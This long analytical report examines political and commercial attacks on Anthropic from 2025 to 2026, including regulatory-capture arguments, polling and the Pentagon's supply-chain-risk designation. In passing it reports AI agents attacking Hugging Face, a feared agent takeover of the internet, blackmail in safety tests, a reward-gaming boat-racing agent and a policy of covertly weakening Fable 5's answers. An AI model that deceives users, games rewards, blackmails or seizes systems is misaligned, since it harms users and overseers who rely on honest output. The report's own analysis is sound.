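Critics also use the backgrounds of Anthropic's staff to explain its positions. The PJ Media opinion article *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* argues that the company hired a significant number of former Biden officials who had designed the AI policies Trump was undoing. The best-known examples are Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology in Biden's White House. The article's main criticism is that Anthropic opposed selling advanced chips to China, and it cites the hires to suggest that the company did so for partisan reasons.

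The charge is partly fair, because people who wrote a policy in government are likely to keep supporting it. But a company can support export controls without employing anyone from the Biden administration. Chhabra and Buchanan are also not safety researchers, so Anthropic could have avoided this criticism without changing its safety teams.

Anthropic has answered that its concerns are not partisan. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that managing the effects of AI should be a matter of "policy over politics". In February 2026 the company appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. The same month it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation and describes itself as bipartisan. This did not convince critics such as PJ Media, which complained that Anthropic was backing candidates who had called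 the president's policies "bigoted". The company could stop such donations without dismissing any researchers.

Changing who spoke for Anthropic seems to have improved its relations with part of the government. Brown, the chief compute officer, became the company's public representative in Washington in the summer of 2026 and publicly praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick then said the company had "gotten religion". But the Pentagon kept its designation of the company, which suggests staff affiliations were at most a small part of that dispute.

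The other common charge is that safety staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its funders have spent heavily on AI safety. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who has also invested in Anthropic. Three prominent advocates of AI safety reposted Coxon's resignation announcement within 15 minutes. One was Kokotajlo, which shows that someone who leaves a safety team can remain a critic for years.

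David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued on a podcast that Jacob Coxon's message had reached the public through an existing advocacy network, according to *Follow the Power*, a supporter's account by Amuse on X. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, similarly described the publicity as the work of an organised ideological group in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), though he thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm had helped arrange Coxon's interviews, although he had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third party. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

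This is reasonable evidence that Coxon had help with publicity, but much weaker evidence that the publicity was meant to benefit Anthropic. Critics who believe the campaign aimed at regulation that would suit the largest companies have to explain why a company preparing to sell shares would want a former employee to tell 100 million people that it was gambling with their lives. The supporter also concedes that no document shows Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who also funds safety groups, directing anyone's post.

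Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Critics could easily respond that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and co-founded the largest philanthropy associated with the movement.

Even the private beliefs of staff can become news. In November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many people at the company thought humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Its examples included an old product slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Amodei replied that he opposed handing government to AI and that Axios had confused this with automating particular tasks. *Anthropic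 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. The shares fell below their first-day price that day, though their start had already been rocky. The story concerned Anthropic's employees in general, so a smaller safety team might have made little difference.

### Recruitment and retention

The best figures on recruitment come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. In 2025 it estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

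These figures are consistent with the view that a reputation for safety attracts staff, but don't prove it. Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares were rising, which gave people another reason to join and stay. DeepMind's retention was almost as good. The figures also predate the departures of 2026 and cover engineers in general.

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, to continue much the same research. Coxon moved for the company's safety reputation but kept working on pretraining, which suggests that the reputation also attracts people who make models more capable, whom every developer is trying to hire. A company that loses that reputation may lose some of them too. Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" in order to build AI more safely. He may know more cautious people than the average employee does, but an employer that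 ignored this group would be taking a risk.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026, showed that this sympathy reached the top of several companies. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, and warned of the competitive pressure on any company acting alone.

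The named signatories are senior, so the statement is weak evidence of what ordinary employees think. It suggests, though, that a company cannot avoid such views by keeping its safety teams small. Meta has never made safety its selling point, yet its chief AI scientist signed two months before Mark Zuckerberg argued against a broad slowdown. Because the signatories came from rival companies, Anthropic's critics also had less reason to treat the statement as one company's sales pitch.

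### Teams that companies dissolved

OpenAI has disbanded at least three teams concerned with safety or its mission. It dissolved the superalignment team after Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, saying it would integrate the work across its research. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it broke up a small Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, and called the change routine reorganisation.

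Other companies gave similar explanations. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and said moving most members to its generative AI group would bring them closer to product development. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during wider job cuts, and said it had more people working on responsible AI across its product teams. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an earlier meeting in which a Microsoft manager described pressure from senior executives to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

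Integration can be a sensible reason to break up a safety team, because safety researchers who work beside product engineers may catch faults earlier. It also makes the work harder for outsiders to follow, because people who no longer form a team are hard to count. Fear of political punishment does not appear in the companies' explanations or in the complaints of former staff. Leike and the Microsoft recording both point to competition over products.

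Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and left when the company disbanded it, gave the account most closely linked to reputation. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important because OpenAI had become so high-profile and reviewed its output from so many angles. His account suggests that concern for reputation restricted what OpenAI's researchers could publish. It doesn't show that OpenAI closed his team to protect its image, and he gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be independent.

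## The accusation of fear-mongering and how the public received it

David Sacks suspected Anthropic's motives well before he accused it of regulatory capture. On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, kept putting out "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign, reports that his examples included warnings about job losses and biological weapons. Sacks agreed that people could reasonably worry about such things, but he thought Anthropic had inflated them and had "an agenda".

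The accusation of fear-mongering could make publishing safety research harmful to Anthropic, because a frank account of a fault can look like an attempt to frighten people. If officials and customers come to believe that Anthropic exaggerates, every new finding gives them another reason to distrust it. But they could also get that impression from the company's lobbying and its leaders' essays, without reading any test results.

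### From Clark's essay to the "hoax"

*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk published in October, provoked Sacks's best-known attack. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light, the shapes are real creatures. He wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". As evidence he cited the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had launched the month before. The card showed a jump in situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew what it was.

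A published finding helped inspire the essay that Sacks attacked, but his complaint was about state regulation and start-ups and did not depend on the system card. Clark had also asked for rules that would bind his own company. He told people worried about misaligned AI to demand information from the labs: "Force us to publish details on this."

In April 2026, Sacks turned to the research itself, claiming that Anthropic tends to release an alarming study alongside a new product. By August he had returned to the subject of regulation. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a body to test models before release, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker.

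Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

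His plan had three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, which would require an antitrust exemption. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and did not promise to slow down alone. With that commitment, Anthropic was still giving up part of its power to stay silent, because the evaluators could publish without its editorial control, and it could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely unflattering.

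Several rival chief executives backed the essay within two days, but President Trump did not. In posts on 14 September, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him. In another post, Trump blamed the Democrats and compared the alarm to a "Global Warming Scam" (indy100, *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*).

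That day Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience, though he conceded that "we have to be careful". ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports that he had also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested the panic was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and the threat from open-source AI.

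The campaign then became more personal. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, describe a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump that circulated in the White House in late September. It called Amodei a builder of the effective altruism network, though he says he is not part of the movement. It also attacked the movement over abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly tying him to those ideas. A senior official told them that, months earlier, White House staff had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

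| Date | Critic | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sacks | Warnings about jobs and biological weapons |
| October 2025 | Sacks | Clark's essay and support for state regulation |
| April 2026 | Sacks | Alarming studies released with products |
| August 2026 | Sacks | A proposed body to test models before release |
| September 2026 | Trump | Calls for regulation and slower development |
| September 2026 | Memo by a Trump adviser | Amodei's links to effective altruism |

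Only the April 2026 attack was mainly about published research. Another grievance was chip exports. In January 2026, Amodei said that letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark Thompson recalled in an interview with Clark.

Both essays drew on research. Clark's would have been less striking without the system card, and Amodei's relied on an investigation by METR, the outside evaluator, into the Hugging Face attack. But an executive who wanted to avoid the president's anger could have stopped publishing essays and kept publishing system cards.

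### Launch dates

Sacks's claim about product launches is partly true because Anthropic deliberately publishes a system card with each major model, so that buyers know about its faults before they use it. Google drew criticism for publishing one late. Counting system cards as evidence of a publicity strategy would mean blaming Anthropic for disclosing on time. The claim is more interesting when applied to the studies and essays that Anthropic could publish whenever it likes.

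Their timing is mixed:

- Anthropic published its blackmail tests of 16 models in June 2025, a month after it launched Claude Opus 4. Claude tied for the worst rate, which would be a strange way to sell it.
- Clark's essay appeared two weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and two days before Haiku 4.5, which fits Sacks's claim.
- In April 2026 Anthropic described the alarming hacking abilities of its Mythos model but did not put the model on general sale. A sceptic could call this advance publicity for Fable 5, a model of the same class that it released to the public in June.
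- Amodei published a second essay on 30 November 2026. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and sold shares to the public earlier that month. But the essay also announced that the company had delayed training its next model.

Anthropic launches models so often that some of its studies will inevitably come out near a launch. Suppose a company launches six models a year at even intervals, and a critic counts any study published within two weeks before or after a launch as accompanying it. About 28 days in every 61 would qualify, so a study published on a random day would have a 46% chance of being counted. Even a damning-sounding record, with at least four out of five studies near a launch, would occur by chance about one time in seven.

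Internal records of when Anthropic finished its studies would be better evidence. Sacks would have a strong case if Anthropic had held alarming results back for months to release them on launch day, but not if it published them as soon as they were ready.

### The regulatory capture argument

Critics who call Anthropic's warnings a commercial strategy usually argue that the warnings attract customers, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones.

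Sacks thinks regulation would enrich Anthropic, while Trump asked why the company would seek rules that could bankrupt it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers Trump's question with an argument the economist George Stigler made half a century ago, that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. If Stigler is right, a company may welcome a rule that raises its costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs by more.

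#### Do warnings attract customers?

Some warnings about AI probably attract customers. A bank that reads that Claude can find flaws in software may want Claude to check the bank's own software. News that Claude attempted blackmail in a test is less attractive, because it suggests the model may not follow the bank's instructions. The premise that warnings attract customers is therefore more plausible for warnings about abilities than for reports of failure modes, which are the main subject of the argument about disclosure.

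Anthropic's critics can quote Amodei to support the premise that the company gains commercially from its reputation for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company gains by being responsible and its competitors copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) likewise describes Anthropic as presenting itself, in contrast to OpenAI and xAI, as the only company people can trust. This commercial benefit is real, but it comes from a reputation for care rather than from frightening people into buying.

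Some evidence also counts against the accusation. Curi and Caputo report that Huang and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to spread a more hopeful message about AI because they worry about a public backlash, so they presumably don't think that fear sells. Reporter.gr's *Τραμπ* reports that shares in AI companies also fell after Amodei's September essay, as investors considered the possibility of more oversight. Anthropic was about to sell shares of its own, so a fall in the sector was a bad result if the essay was meant as marketing. But Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the November essay, after an unsteady first week of trading. Neither price movement is strong evidence on its own.

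#### Does regulation burden small rivals more?

This premise is stronger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* starts its case with the evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier developer. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as one of them for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion revenue run rate that Reuters reported for July 2026. The same contract would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 40% of that revenue.

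A smaller developer would presumably need less evaluation and could buy it more cheaply. The law can also exempt small companies. In his October 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei noted that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. An exemption like SB 53's protects a new company with twenty employees, but it does not help companies just large enough to threaten Anthropic, and the capture argument is most convincing for those companies.

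Open-source developers may have a different problem, because anyone can run and alter the models they release. They would find it hard to comply with a rule that assumed developers could monitor a model after release. The American Conservative suggests that such models may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, and notes that Amodei's essay did not mention them. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, goes further and argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating.

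The effect of a speed limit depends on whom it covers. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival. If both must wait 75 days, Anthropic keeps its lead and has less reason to worry about being overtaken. If only the most capable models have to wait, the rival can use those 75 days to close much of the gap.

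#### Does it follow that the warnings are strategic?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a company can benefit from saying something it also believes. Cynics and sincere believers would both warn the public, so we can't tell from the warnings alone whether the people giving them are sincere. What those people did before they had anything to sell, and what they have given up since, is better evidence.

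Clark and Amodei have a good answer to the charge that their fears are insincere. In December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI playing a boat-racing game that had learned to drive in circles collecting points, repeatedly setting its boat on fire and never finishing the race. They were therefore writing about this problem more than four years before Anthropic existed, and Clark wrote in 2025 that it had not changed. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that the two men "aren't faking it".

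The evidence of sacrifice is less clear. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Outsiders can see the delay, but not how far it set the company back or whether the model would have been ready anyway. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is better evidence that it will make sacrifices for a principle, although that principle concerned how others could use its models.

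Amodei could sincerely favour a rule that suits his company, so his sincerity would not prove his proposals fair. The American Conservative allows that he may have benevolent intentions and asks who would benefit from the rules. This is the better form of the argument because it doesn't depend on knowing his motives. Because it concerns regulation, Anthropic could answer it by supporting different rules, without withholding any research.

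Anthropic's warnings can also lead to laws it does not want, which makes it harder to argue that they are a plan to win favourable regulation. After Amodei's November essay, Representative Greg Casar said "Blog posts are nice" but that laws were better, and promoted a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. A company that wanted a little protective regulation would be taking a considerable risk by telling voters that its industry could end in catastrophe.

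### Critics who want more safety or more openness

Some of Anthropic's critics share Sacks's suspicion of its motives but want the opposite policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected the harm chatbots do now, such as ordinary errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware. Khlaaf said that once the company saw safety was no longer in its interest, it dropped the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

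Khlaaf criticizes what Anthropic chooses to look for. A lab that publishes a dramatic test of blackmail may look candid while saying little about the mistakes its customers encounter every day. If she is right, the company has chosen disclosures that suit its image, and they probably do it little harm. The charge is not entirely fair, since Anthropic's system cards also cover misuse, but a company's choice of tests affects which risks the public hears about.

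Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but considers the company hypocritical for building AI anyway. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation is not enough and called for an indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. Neither man would be satisfied if Anthropic published less, and both would probably see it as confirmation of their views.

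#### The hidden limits on Fable 5

The most damaging episode for Anthropic's reputation among researchers began with a paragraph in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the paragraph covered requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. The model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers without telling the user.

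The model's hidden limits differed from its limits on cybersecurity and biology, where users saw a notice that a less powerful model was taking over. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that they would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined the model telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part".

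Dean Ball, a former adviser in the White House's science office, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Critics who made this argument had previously relied mainly on rules that Anthropic wanted governments to adopt. Now they could point to an action Anthropic itself had taken, in the name of safety, that directly handicapped its competitors.

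Anthropic apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limits but promised to make them visible. This addressed the complaint about deception but not Howard's complaint about unequal access.

The paragraph announced a policy of deceiving customers rather than reporting a failure mode that researchers had discovered, and most of the anger was about the policy. Disclosure seems to have played a part, because the limits affected so few requests that users might not have noticed them for months if Anthropic had not written them down. But it would be wrong to conclude that the company should have left out the paragraph. A former employee or a patient user could have exposed the limits later, and Anthropic would then have had to explain the secrecy too.

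### What voters think

Most Americans, including most Republicans, want more regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

Other pollsters worded the question differently. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia by telephone whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. ITPro cites a University of Maryland study on whether a government agency should regulate and monitor AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos that asked about AI's effects rather than the law.

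| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia, October 2026 | Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% | 82% | – | 61% |
| University of Maryland | A government agency should regulate and monitor AI | – | 85% | – | 79% |
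| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk that AI leads to human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The Republican majorities are too large to be explained by sampling error. The Georgia poll had an overall margin of error of 3.1 points. If 400 of its respondents were Republicans, the margin for them would be about 5 points, which still leaves 61% well above half. The higher Republican figure in the Maryland study may be partly due to its wording, since people may like an agency that monitors AI more than "more regulation".

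Trump and Sacks are therefore at odds with most of their party's voters on regulation. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the ABC poll, adds that majorities in both parties think the federal government does too little to regulate AI. It also reports that 67% of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI. The White House replied that the president was determined to keep America in the lead while protecting consumers.

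Trump is closer to his voters on the danger of AI than on regulation. He calls the extinction warnings a hoax, and only 24% of Republicans see a high risk of extinction, while 51% think AI is good for society. But he also rejects regulation that many of his voters want. A Republican voter can think Amodei's worst fears are far-fetched and still want the government to police hacking, which majorities in every party consider a high risk.

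The disagreement may do him little harm, because people still rank AI below inflation and the economy, according to Navigator Research. The political setting is changing anyway. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, although Trump will remain president. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative *National Review*, says Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

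The September warnings don't seem to have turned the public further against AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Part of the change may be chance, but it still counts against the view that public warnings from AI companies must damage the whole industry. An improvement for AI in general could, however, hide a loss for Anthropic.

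Polls on trust usually treat the companies as a group. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of Big Tech runs across party lines. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) likewise asks about the leaders of all major AI companies together. These polls can't show whether people trust a company that publishes its faults more than one that does not. None of the questions described here mentions Anthropic or its dispute with the Pentagon, so a Republican who wants a federal regulator may still agree with Sacks about Anthropic.

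Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, from outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. This favours Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, since the public might believe their reports more readily than a company's own system card. It also explains why The American Conservative attacked the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that some of METR's funding comes from the philanthropy that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic co-founded. Anthropic's payments to Accenture raise a simpler problem, because an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has an obvious reason not to upset it.

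## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings

In July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The following March it designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain federal work. Attacks by David Sacks and other critics had done Anthropic little measurable harm, but the company feared that this dispute would cost it billions of dollars. It therefore matters what the Pentagon was punishing, and two federal courts have reached different answers.

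### From agreement to designation

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still contained two usage restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

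Anthropic could not enforce these restrictions technically because it had no access to the models once the Pentagon was running them and could not see users' prompts. It relied on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

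Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, including their "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic's knowledge of failure modes was therefore part of its reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and a lab that had never studied them would have had less reason to refuse.

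Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with *The New York Times* in February.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

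In his remark about other vendors, Hegseth compared the companies by their objections to military uses, not by what they had published about their models. The remark therefore only resembles the argument that rivals profit by staying silent. He did not tell Anthropic that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump responded the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military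 could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Michael wrote a memo dated 2 March to justify the designation, and Hegseth signed it on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

### What the Pentagon held against Anthropic

Lin's order describes Michael's four-page memo as the government's entire rationale. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, while still negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

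Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and, he said, had asked for a role in approving operations. It had then begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He also warned that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

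The government later gave more reasons in court, including that Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The table compares the government's main grounds with Lin's findings.

| Ground | What Lin found |
|---|---|
| Contract terms stricter than the law | The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk |
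| A claimed right to approve operations | Michael later traced this to a discussion of exceptions that the Pentagon could request by telephone |
| Statements to the press and the public | These were direct evidence that the government was retaliating against speech |
| An executive's question about a military operation | Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use |
| Claude's refusals at the disease-control agency | The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix |
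| The power to disable or alter Claude during operations | Anthropic had no such power, and the government stopped relying on this claim |
| The opacity of AI models | The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models |

None of these grounds is a published finding about a failure mode. Amodei's January essay took up 88 pages of the government's file, but it was an argument about policy. The omission is striking because a suitable finding was easy to get. The clip of Anthropic's UK policy chief agreeing that Claude had been ready to kill someone appeared on X less than three weeks before Michael wrote his memo. An official looking for reasons to distrust Claude could have quoted that clip or the blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 system card.

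The government did rely on a general claim that safety research supports. Michael warned that a model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and in May two appeals court judges raised similar worries. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Published tests of deception help establish that AI models can be unpredictable. But every company's models can be unpredictable, and the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

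Anthropic also publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow, which it calls Claude's constitution. Lin did not list the document among the government's grounds. But according to Mondaq's legal summary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. Publishing the principles may make it easier for an official to object to them, but a lab that kept them secret could train its model the same way and create the same risk.

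### Two laws and two definitions of risk

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Lawfare noted in its coverage of the hearing before Lin. One went to Lin's court in California and the other to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Congress passed the original version of this law after becoming concerned in 2010 that foreign suppliers could leave military computer systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled on 27 August that this definition covers hidden sabotage but not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She reasoned that the law would place no real limit on the secretary's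 power if refusing a contract term made a company an adversary.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law.

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, reports that the majority held that the 2018 law does not require malicious intent, so it was enough that Claude could be a risk. The majority took the phrase "otherwise manipulate" to cover simply arranging, operating or controlling a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's later petition, reports that the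 majority concluded the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation |

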